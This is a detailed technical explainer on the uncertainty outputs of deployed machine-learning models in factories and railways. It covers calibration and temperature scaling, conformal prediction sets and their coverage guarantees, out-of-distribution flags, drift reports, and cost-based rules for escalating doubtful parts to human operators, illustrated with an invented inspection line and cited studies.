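# Uncertainty outputs for operators of deployed machine-learning models: prediction sets, out-of-distribution flags and drift reports

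## What a deployed model can tell the person supervising it

Factories, railways and telecom networks use machine-learning models to make routine predictions, such as whether a part has a defect, when a bearing will wear out, or which alarm points to a real fault. The model, or software running beside it, can also produce four kinds of output that indicate how much to trust the predictions. Calibrated confidence and prediction sets each describe one prediction. An out-of-distribution (OOD) flag describes one input, whatever the model predicted for it. A drift report describes a whole batch of inputs, often thousands at a time.

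These outputs go to different people. The operator supervises the process in real time and acts on single predictions or alerts. The model owner is the engineer or team responsible for the model's performance and for retraining or, if necessary, withdrawing it. An escalation occurs when a case passes from the model to a person for a decision.

### An invented inspection line

In this invented example, a camera photographs 2,000 metal parts on a belt during an eight-hour shift, about one every 14 seconds. A model labels each image as good, scratch, dent or contamination. One operator watches the screen and can take a part off the belt for a closer look.

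*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) examines four categories of printing defect on electric shaver chassis from a real production line. Defects are rare, and each category points to a different cause further up the line, so a wrong label can send someone to repair the wrong machine.

### The four outputs

Confidence is a number attached to a label, such as "scratch, 0.92". It is calibrated if about 92% of the predictions the model makes at 0.92 are right. The obvious use is to have a person take over when confidence falls below a cut-off. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) applies such a cut-off to a classifier of surface defects, and both of the classifier's errors on the test images had a confidence below 0.60. Two errors are little evidence, though, and the developers had not yet calibrated the scores.

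A prediction set replaces the single label with a list. For one part the list might be "scratch" alone, called a singleton, and for a less clear image it might be "scratch or dent". The method sizes these lists so that, over many parts, they contain the true label at a rate the plant chose in advance, say 90%. The share of lists that do contain it is called the coverage. Where the model predicts a quantity, the set is an interval. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) computed such intervals for the quality of a chemical made by Merck and compared them with the plant's control limits. A predicted value can lie well inside the limits while much of its interval lies outside, and an operator who saw only the value would miss that risk.

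An OOD flag indicates whether the image resembles the training data, regardless of its label. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking data, describes one method, which measures the distance from the new image to its nearest neighbours among the training images and flags the image if that distance is too large. An image can be unfamiliar in two ways, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the approved operating domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have met too few examples to learn it. On the inspection line, the equivalents would be a stray part from another product and an approved part from a mould the plant rarely uses.

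A drift report compares a recent batch, such as the last shift's 2,000 images, with a reference batch from a period when the model performed acceptably. It usually gives a distance between the two batches or the result of a statistical test, sometimes broken down by features such as brightness and contrast. It does not identify individual parts for the operator to inspect.

### Training data, calibration data and late labels

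Engineers train the model on a training set, here images whose labels people have checked. They keep other labelled images, the calibration set, out of training and use them to set thresholds, such as the confidence below which a part goes to the operator. A model usually does better on images it has trained on than on new ones, so thresholds set with the training set would be based on an overestimate of its performance on new images.

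Conformal prediction, the standard method for building prediction sets, commonly uses this split, as *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new cases together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. If new parts come from a different distribution, coverage can fall short of the chosen rate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) aims to measure and reduce this shortfall.

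True labels become scarce once the line is running, because someone has to examine a part to label it. On the hypothetical line, the operator mostly examines the parts the model sends over. If the model passes a dented part as good, the part ships, and the correct label arrives weeks later through a customer complaint, if at all. The labeled parts are also a skewed sample, since they include few that the model classified with high confidence.

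Other industries have the same problem. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) list missing labels among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended. They focus on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too.

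When labels arrive late, monitoring runs on what *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls two clocks. Measures that need labels, such as accuracy, lag by the length of the delay, while those that need only inputs, such as OOD flags and most drift reports, can stay current. The model can issue confidence scores and prediction sets immediately, but checking that they are still reliable requires fresh labels.

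*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a deployment with 300 cases a day and an alert for falling precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). The alert came soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but lagged by several simulation steps, each about 1.7 days long, when labels were a week late.

### Who can act, and how soon

| Output | Who can act on it | Time | Possible action on the inspection line |
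|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or prediction set for one part | Operator | Seconds | Accept the label, or take the part off the belt and look |
| OOD flag on one part | Operator | Seconds | Set the part aside, whatever its label |
| A run of OOD flags | Shift engineer | Hours | Check the lens, the lamp and the latest delivery of material |
| Drift report | Model owner | Days or weeks | Label a sample; recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the model |

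The computer is rarely the slowest part of an operator's check. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a cell in a working factory where detections reached the operator's screen about half a second after the camera took the frame. The whole quality check took 61 seconds per unit, down from 82. On the invented line, four more parts would go by during a one-minute look.

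The shift engineer, who keeps the equipment running, looks for patterns across many parts. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) predicts that human inspectors will stop scanning every metre of carpet and instead judge the cases a model flags. It treats a sudden change in the rate of flags as a reason to investigate. If the rate triples by mid-morning, a smeared lens is a better first guess than a run of unusual parts, and the engineer can clean the lens without a data scientist's help.

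Estimates of how quickly a model's owner can update it vary. Gao and colleagues tried several retraining schedules on five years of production records and recommend retraining every five batches, or roughly every ten days at three to four batches a week. But this was a test on past data, with the measured quality of each batch already on file. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) reports that a correction can take weeks to months in regulated factories. The quality engineers there see a model's errors every day but cannot retrain it, and the machine-learning engineers who could retrain it do not see the errors.

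The division of labour in the table is a reasonable default rather than an established standard. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the configuring and investigating. It is less clear who those people should be. A participant in one of NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

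### False alarms

The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set off an alert. A normal case is a familiar part for an OOD flag and an unchanged batch for a drift report. Engineers largely choose this rate when they set the threshold. They score a set of normal images and put the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of their scores. About one normal part in a hundred will then exceed it, as long as new parts score like the old ones.

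On a hypothetical line that inspects 2,000 parts per eight-hour shift, nearly all of them normal, a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred means about 20 false alarms a shift, or one every 24 minutes. Abbas and colleagues set the threshold of their anomaly detector at the 90th percentile of scores on normal training images. The same choice on this line would produce about 200 false alarms a shift, or about one every two and a half minutes.

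A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real anomalies. Hodge and colleagues therefore want requirements to state the false positive rate at a given true positive rate, which is the share of real anomalies that the detector catches. The two rates don't determine the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, because that also depends on how rare the problems are.

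### Three ways the data can change

Write X for the image of a part and Y for its true label. The joint distribution of the two, P(X, Y), splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Each kind of shift (many authors say "drift") is a change in one of these components.

A covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, images darken as the lamp above the belt ages, but a scratch is still labelled a scratch. In carpet factories, new yarn lots and dye batches cause this kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues also list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings as causes.

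Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a worn gripper raises the share of dented parts from 1% to 4%, but the dents look the same as before. A model trained at the old rate will tend to classify too many parts as good.

In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, a customer tightens the specification, so a hairline mark that used to pass as good now counts as a scratch. The parts and images are the same as before, so only new labels can reveal the problem, and comparing new images with old ones cannot. Concept shift is also the least monitored property. Naveed and colleagues found only two sources among their 94 that track it.

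Real events rarely fit a single category. During the five years that Gao and colleagues studied, a raw-material supplier moved production to another site, and the measurements from before and after the move formed two separate clusters. Over the same period, wear and ageing materials slowly shifted the data.

The same shift in recorded data can come from a change in the world or from a change in how the system records it, a problem central to the work of Leest and colleagues. Suppose dark specks start to appear in many images. Oil may be dripping onto the parts, so contamination really has become more common. Or the lens may be dirty, so specks that used to indicate contamination now appear on images of good parts. A drift report could look much the same in both cases, but the operator would need to call a mechanic in the first and clean the lens in the second.

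### When the outputs disagree

The four outputs measure different things, so they can conflict without any of them being faulty. Suppose a part has a crack, but the model has no label for cracks and its training set contained no images of them. The model returns "scratch" with a confidence of 0.98, and the prediction set contains only "scratch". The OOD flag is still raised, because the image lies far from anything in the training set. An operator who looked only at the confidence would send the part to be polished.

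The high number comes from the way most classifiers compute confidence. A function called softmax turns the model's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one and depend only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of 5 for scratch and 0 for the other three labels give a confidence of 0.98. Scores of −5 for scratch and −10 for the others give the same result. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) makes the general point that softmax ranks the known labels against one another and does not establish that any of them fits. Calibration would not help with the crack, since the calibration set contained no cracks either.

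*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tested classifiers that were right on 96 to 98% of images from species groups in their training data. For groups outside the training data, the classifiers gave a confidence above 0.90 to between 28% and 50% of images, depending on the dataset. The rate for machine parts in a factory could be higher or lower, but softmax calculates confidence in the same way.

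Batches can also mislead by showing drift that does not affect the model's accuracy. The plant replaces the lamp, and the next drift report shows a large change in brightness across all 2,000 images. The model owner has 200 of the parts inspected by hand. The model was right on 194 of them, or 97%, the same accuracy as when the plant installed it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of methods that compare distributions. These methods need no labels, but the shifts they find may not affect performance.

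A drift report with no alerts doesn't prove that the model is working well either. Three cracked parts among 2,000 would barely change a statistic computed over the whole batch, and DataEval gives this dilution as a reason to run OOD detection alongside drift detection. Larger problems can also go undetected. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

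## Calibrated confidence and the decision to ask for review

If people are to check only the doubtful parts, the plant needs a cut-off, and a cut-off on confidence works only if the confidence is close to a real probability. The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

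Nobody can check calibration exactly, because confidence is continuous and a finite data set may not contain two predictions with the same confidence. Engineers instead group predictions into ranges, called bins, and make a reliability table that compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy.

### A reliability table and its summary number

The steel-defect classifier in *RobustDefect-LLM* provides a real example, based on 270 test images.

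| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 85.7% | 35.1 points |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 100% | 20.1 points |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 93.1% | 100% | 6.9 points |

Accuracy is higher than confidence in every row, so this model is underconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the images:

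ECE = (14/270 × 35.1) + (223/270 × 20.1) + (33/270 × 6.9) ≈ 19 points.

Three bins are coarse compared with the 15 that Guo and colleagues used, and overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. A low ECE doesn't mean the scores are useful, either. A model that is right on 97% of parts and reports 0.97 for every one of them has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help an operator choose which parts to inspect.

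### Why raw softmax scores are not probabilities

Softmax does not ensure that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and training can create a gap between score and accuracy. The training loss falls as the score for the correct label rises, so a large network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the loss by raising the scores for those correct labels.

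Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those images got worse. A network of the same depth had an ECE of 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for a much smaller and less accurate one. The large network was overconfident and the steel classifier is underconfident, so engineers have to measure which way their own model errs.

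### Temperature scaling

After training, temperature scaling corrects the confidence scores with a single number, T. Software divides the raw scores for an image by T and then applies softmax. With T = 2, raw scores of 5 for scratch and 0 for the other three labels become 2.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.80. A T below 1 raises confidence. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same.

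To find T, engineers run the model on the calibration set and save the raw scores. For each trial value of T, they compute the probability that the rescaled scores give to each image's true label, take the negative logarithm, and average over the set. This average, the cross-entropy, is large when true labels get low probabilities, so they keep the T that makes it smallest. The search takes a fraction of a second, and in the CIFAR-100 example it cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

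The method is now part of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, but it can fail for accurate models. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that there is a single best T if the calibration set contains at least one misclassified image. If it contains none, a smaller T always fits better, and the method pushes every confidence towards 100%. A classifier with the steel classifier's accuracy (268 of 270 images correct) would make no errors on about 48% of calibration sets of 100 images.

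They suggest keeping T at 1 or above as one safeguard, so that scaling can never raise confidence. That would leave an underconfident model like the steel classifier uncorrected, so a larger calibration set is better for that model.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that a review costs 2 and a wrong decision costs 50, in any unit, and that the reviewer is always right. Let e be the chance that the model's label is wrong, which is one minus the calibrated confidence. Accepting the label has an expected cost of 50e, and a review costs 2 whatever the label. Escalation is cheaper when

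50e > 2, or e > 0.04.

The plant should therefore escalate parts with a confidence below 0.96.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer errs at rate r, and these errors also cost 50, a review has an expected cost of 2 + 50r. The condition becomes

50e > 2 + 50r, or e > 0.04 + r.

The plant should escalate when the chance of error exceeds 0.07 if r = 0.03, or 0.14 if r = 0.10, so it should send fewer parts to a less reliable reviewer.

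Measuring r on ordinary parts would underestimate it, because the escalated parts are harder. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about a hairline mark, and the reviewer is wrong about such marks 18% of the time. A review then saves an average of 50 × (0.20 − 0.18) = 1 and costs 2. A plant that assumed r = 0.03 would send all these parts to the operator and lose an average of 1 on each.

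The cost of an error can also depend on the label. If wrongly passing a part as good costs 50, wrongly scrapping a good part as scratched costs 5, and review by a perfect reviewer costs 2, then the cut-off for "good" is still 0.96, but the cut-off for "scratch" is 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. A single cut-off would be wrong for at least one of these labels.

The steel images show how much a badly placed cut-off can cost. *RobustDefect-LLM* sends every image with a confidence below 0.90 to a person, which came to 237 of the 270. At the costs above, those reviews would cost 474, while accepting every label would cost 100, for the two errors. Reviewing just the 14 images below 0.60 would cost 28 and, with a perfect reviewer, catch both errors. That cut-off was picked after seeing the answers, and two errors are too few to rely on, but the table does show that most of the reviews came from underconfident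 scores.

The rule also assumes that the operator has no relevant information beyond what the model has. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cut-off on a calibrated probability is the best policy under that assumption, but can fail when the person has other information. For example, an operator who knows that the gripper slipped an hour ago, which no image shows, could be right to stop a part that the model passes at 0.98.

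### Right on average, wrong for one camera

Calibration groups predictions only by confidence, so within a group, underconfidence on some inputs can offset overconfidence on others. Suppose two cameras feed the same model, which reports 0.97 confidence for 1,500 parts from camera A and 500 from camera B. It is right on 99% of the parts from A and 91% of those from B, for a total of 1,940 correct out of 2,000, or exactly 97%.

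A reliability table for the whole line would show perfect calibration, and the cost rule with a perfect reviewer would accept all 2,000 labels. That is the wrong decision for camera B, where the chance of error is 0.09, so accepting a label costs 4.5 on average and a review costs 2. The plant loses an average of 2.5 on each of the 500 parts. The same thing can happen with a rare product, a night shift or a new supplier.

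A worn or dirty camera could easily produce such a difference. When the developers of RobustDefect-LLM added mild blur, noise and brightness changes to their test images, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 87.8%. Confidence would have to fall by the same amount to stay as well calibrated, and a temperature fitted on clean images does not ensure that it will. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison of calibration methods in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data shifted. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are harder to handle and need a separate flag.

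The obvious remedy is a separate reliability table, and if necessary a separate temperature, for each camera and product, but finding enough labelled images is difficult. All 33 steel images with a confidence of at least 0.90 were classified correctly, but the 95% confidence interval for accuracy in that group is 89.4% to 100%. The error rate could therefore be well above the 4% at which review becomes worthwhile. Ruling out a rate above 4% with 95% confidence would take 74 images, all classified correctly.

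Multicalibration aims for calibration in many overlapping groups at once, such as every combination of camera, product and shift. Hullman and colleagues consider its data requirements impractical for many problems with more than a few labels. A plant will probably do better to calibrate within the few groups where it has reason to expect a difference.

### How people respond to a displayed confidence

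Software can apply the cut-off automatically, so the operator doesn't have to interpret the number. Many interfaces still show the number, including the inspection app in RobustDefect-LLM, and people respond to it.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people judged whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). The calibrated AI's help raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was only 7.2 points with the overconfident AI, whose advice people adopted too often, and 6.5 with the underconfident one, whose advice they adopted too rarely. Only about a quarter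 of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised what was wrong with it.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice photographs. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but the gains in accuracy were 8.0 and 7.0 points, not significantly better than without the warning. People who knew that the AI was overconfident adopted its advice 46% of the time instead of 70%, and rejected more of its correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones. They also trusted its predictions less, although these were as accurate as before.

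People can learn to correct for miscalibration if they get enough feedback. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people each judged whether an AI was right in 50 trials, seeing only its confidence, and were told the answer after each one. Between the first ten and last ten trials, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt. The task was easier than most real ones, since someone who used the confidence perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. Operators on a production line also rarely get such prompt feedback.

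Better calibration does not always change behaviour. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 150 people used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity and 175 used repayment forecasts to decide on loans. Calibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but neither trust nor the correlation between forecasts and decisions changed noticeably.

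That correlation is a crude measure, though, because the calibration method never reverses the order of the forecasts. People who cancel more often when the forecast is higher will show a strong correlation with or without calibration. The result is therefore compatible with the city-photo experiments, which measured whether the final answers were right.

Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated probabilities for how people perceive them. On the curve they used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so the system displays a higher number to compensate. The displayed number is then no longer calibrated, so a plant that tried this would have to keep the original for its cost rule. Following a forecast more closely also does not necessarily make a decision better.

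Experts respond to confidence scores too. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. Compared with showing no confidence score, showing a confidence below 90% reduced trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and agreement by 0.19, and the clinicians took longer over those suggestions. The abstract reports that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase in the results was 0.10 points and not statistically significant.

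The study also reports that high AI confidence lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence of overreliance, because the images without a score always came first and the high- and low-confidence images may have differed in difficulty.

A model that predicts a quantity can give a range instead of a single number. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool to use for seven days that estimated their earnings and recommended working hours. Before using it, drivers who saw ranges rated their trust at 4.18 out of 5, against 3.34 for those who saw single estimates. The difference was no longer significant in the daily ratings or at the end, when the scores were 3.52 for ranges and 3.59 for single estimates. Only 33 drivers completed all seven days. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they paid more attention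 to the optimistic figure than to the average, at least to some extent. An operator who read an interval for product quality that way would overlook the pessimistic half, which matters most.

The format also mattered in recent work on language models. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at spotting its errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI answered questions together, displayed confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched their answers.

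None of these experiments involved trained industrial operators. The factory trial in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* did, and several operators there were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI. The operators also looked at the component 82% less often during inspection than before the system arrived. The paper reports this as a lighter visual workload. It could also affect the cost rule, because an operator who looks at parts less often may become a worse reviewer of the ones the model escalates, which would raise r.

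## Conformal prediction sets and what their guarantee covers

Conformal prediction also starts from the model's softmax scores but does not treat them as probabilities. It sets its cut-off using the scores the model gave to the true labels of parts that people have already checked. The resulting prediction sets contain the true label at the chosen rate even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as the checked parts and the new parts are exchangeable.

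### Building the sets

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set separate from the training set. The plant first chooses an error rate, α. An error rate of 10% means a coverage of 90%. The rest takes four steps, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

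1. Run the trained model on the n calibration parts. Give each part a score of one minus the softmax value of its true label, so that a high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Call this score q.
4. For a new part, compute one minus the softmax value for every possible label. The prediction set contains each label for which the result is at most q.

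With 99 calibration parts and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.72. A label then enters the set if its softmax value is at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Here are three invented parts:

| Good | Scratch | Dent | Contamination | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.02 | scratch |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.06 | scratch, dent |
| 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | empty |

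A coverage target of 90% needs at least 9 calibration parts, 95% needs 19 and 99% needs 99. With only eight parts, a 90% target would require the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the method has to put every label in every set, which keeps the coverage guarantee but makes the sets useless.

### Why the sets reach the chosen coverage

The proof is a counting argument. Add the new part's score for its true label to the 99 calibration scores, which makes 100. Nobody knows the new score yet, because nobody knows the true label, but the proof needs only its rank. If the 100 parts are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. (Assume for now that no two scores are equal.)

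The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is at most q, the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when no more than 89 calibration scores are below the new one, so that the new score ranks between 1st and 90th among the 100. Therefore

P(true label is in the set) = 90/100 = 0.90.

For other values of n and α, the probability is k/(n + 1). Because k is rounded up, this is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

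The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise would give valid coverage, with sets that are random collections of labels. A poor model reaches 90% coverage by producing larger sets, so when a supplier advertises 90% coverage, the plant also needs to know the size of the sets to judge how useful they are.

Exchangeability can fail even if the factory never changes. If the calibration parts are ones the operator took off the belt because they looked doubtful, they will be harder to classify than ordinary parts, so q will be too high and the sets larger than necessary. Calibrating on clean, well-lit sample images would be more dangerous, because q would be too low and coverage would fall below 90%. Also, 99 photographs of the same ten parts are not 99 exchangeable cases, because photographs of one part resemble each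 other more than they resemble photographs of a new part.

### Intervals for numerical predictions

For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a bearing's remaining useful life, the simplest score is the absolute error, the size of the difference between the predicted and actual life. Suppose engineers have one prediction for each of 99 bearings that ran until they wore out, and the 90th smallest error is 12 days. A new bearing with a predicted life of 40 days gets an interval from 28 to 52 days. The same proof applies, because the interval contains the actual life exactly when the error is at most 12 days.

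This gives every bearing an interval of the same width, although some lives are harder to predict than others. One remedy is to divide each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.5, a bearing with an estimated uncertainty of 4 days gets an interval of plus or minus 6 days, and one with an estimated uncertainty of 12 days gets plus or minus 18 days.

Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression where possible. The model learns to predict a low and a high value, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the bearing's life. The score is how far the actual life falls outside that range, and is negative if it falls inside. If q is 3 days, a predicted range of 30 to 55 days becomes 27 to 58. If q is negative, the range shrinks.

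In maintenance, bearings that fail early cost the most, and the 10% that fall outside a two-sided interval could all be early failures. A planner can instead use predicted life minus actual life as the score, which is large only when the model overestimates. If the 90th smallest of these scores is 9 days, a prediction of 40 days gives a lower bound of 31, and on average 90% of bearings will last at least as long as their bound.

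### Coverage for each machine and each defect

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the average over all cases. Like calibration, coverage can be adequate overall but too low for one group.

This is a serious problem for inspection when defects are rare. If 40 of 2,000 parts are defective, the sets could omit the true label for all 40 defective parts and 160 good ones and still reach 90% coverage.

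To guarantee coverage for each machine, engineers group the calibration scores by machine and compute a separate q for each. When a new part arrives, the software uses the q for the machine that made it. The same method works for cameras, so a worn camera would get a higher q and larger sets.

To guarantee coverage for each class of defect, the software computes a separate q for each label from the calibration parts that have that label. Because the new part's true label is unknown, the software tests each candidate label against its own q. Suppose q is 0.45 for "good" and 0.85 for "dent". The set then includes "good" if its softmax value is at least 0.55, and "dent" if its value is at least 0.15. A part with 0.60 for good, 0.22 for dent and little for the other labels gets the set "good or dent", whereas the single cut-off of 0.28 would have given only "good".

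The class-wise guarantee means that, on average, 90% of dented parts get a set that includes "dent". It does not mean that 90% of the parts with "dent" in their sets are dented. If 20 of the 2,000 parts in a shift are dented, about 18 of them will have "dent" in their sets. If 5% of the other 1,980 parts do too, that adds 99, so only about 18 of the 117 parts with "dent" in their sets are dented.

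Class-wise calibration also needs many more labelled parts. If 1% of parts are dented, finding 99 dented ones for the calibration set means checking about 9,900 parts, nearly five shifts of production.

For numerical outputs, coverage can depend on the true value. Gao and colleagues computed 90% intervals for their chemical with a variant that reuses the training data for calibration. Coverage met the target overall but fell below it near the upper control limit, where it matters most for running the plant. Intervals that crossed a control limit identified about 80% of the batches that went out of control, compared with 1.9% for single-value predictions. This is a large improvement, but 90% intervals evidently do not identify 90% of bad batches. The comparison also omits false alarms, which matter because intervals wide enough to cross a limit every time would identify every bad batch.

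Gao and colleagues think the most likely cause is that quality depends on something the plant does not record. A better conformal method could restore coverage near the limit only by widening the intervals, possibly until they are wider than the control range.

### Reading the set on the screen

The 90% guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, before anyone has photographed the new part. The chance that a particular set contains the true label can be higher or lower. Suppose that 1,600 of 2,000 parts get a singleton, which contains the true label 88% of the time, and the other 400 get a larger set, which contains it 98% of the time. Overall coverage is (1,408 + 392)/2,000 = 90%, but an operator who accepts every singleton will be right about only 88% of those parts.

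Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size to find differences in coverage. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input without further assumptions about the data.

Even specialists blur this distinction. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% set containing diseases B and D as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". A more accurate label for the operator's screen would be "Across all parts, about nine lists in ten contain the true label".

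The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. A different set of 99 parts would have given a different q, and so a different coverage for all later parts. With 99 calibration parts and continuous scores, this realised coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 0.90. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is 0.1 here and n is the number of calibration parts, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration parts and about 1 point for 999.

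If many plants each calibrated with 99 parts, roughly one in six would end up with coverage below 87%. Those plants would have made no mistake, but their coverage would stay low until they recalibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

Checking the coverage on new parts adds more randomness, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. If a plant calibrates with 99 parts and then checks the sets on 100 others, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 85% would not be evidence of a fault. To measure coverage more precisely, the plant has to label more parts for both calibration and checking.

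### What an empty set means

An empty set means no label scored well enough to be included. It does not mean the part has no defect, because "good" is one of the labels. If the part's true label is one of the four, an empty set is always a miss and counts towards the 10% of errors the plant has allowed.

A set may be empty because the model found the image ambiguous, as with the third part in the table. But empty sets also appear when the model is more accurate than the coverage target requires. Suppose a model is right on 98% of parts and the target is 90%. Its softmax values for true labels are so high that q comes out at 0.05, and only labels with a softmax value of 0.95 or more enter the set. Two labels cannot both reach 0.95, so every set has one label or none. About 90% of parts get a set with the correct label and at most 2% get a set with a wrong one, which leaves at least 8%, or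 160 parts a shift, with an empty set. The model would have labelled most of those parts correctly.

The plant can avoid this by choosing a higher coverage, such as 98%, or by always including the label with the highest softmax value. The second change can only raise coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates build it into adaptive prediction sets, a version of the method that adds labels from most to least likely until their combined softmax value reaches a calibrated threshold.

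An empty set is also an unreliable OOD flag, because an unfamiliar part, such as the cracked one, can still get a set with one label. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a separate design that deliberately returns an empty set when an OOD detector rejects the input. Operators therefore need to know which design their software uses, because an empty set can mean either that the part is unfamiliar or only that the model is slightly less certain than usual.

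### Railway signals and point machines

The industrial evidence comes mostly from recorded data. Of the studies described here and below, only the one on point machines tested a fault classifier on data from railway equipment in service, and it reports no coverage for its prediction sets.

Researchers at the French railway company SNCF and its partners applied conformal prediction to software that draws boxes around light signals in images filmed from the front of a train. The method adds a margin to each box so that the boxes contain the whole signal at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports results on 1,395 images from 25 lines. Before the correction, 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. With a target of 90%, the share rose to 92.1% with margins in pixels and 89.4% with margins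 proportional to the size of the box. The proportional margins more than doubled the average area of the boxes.

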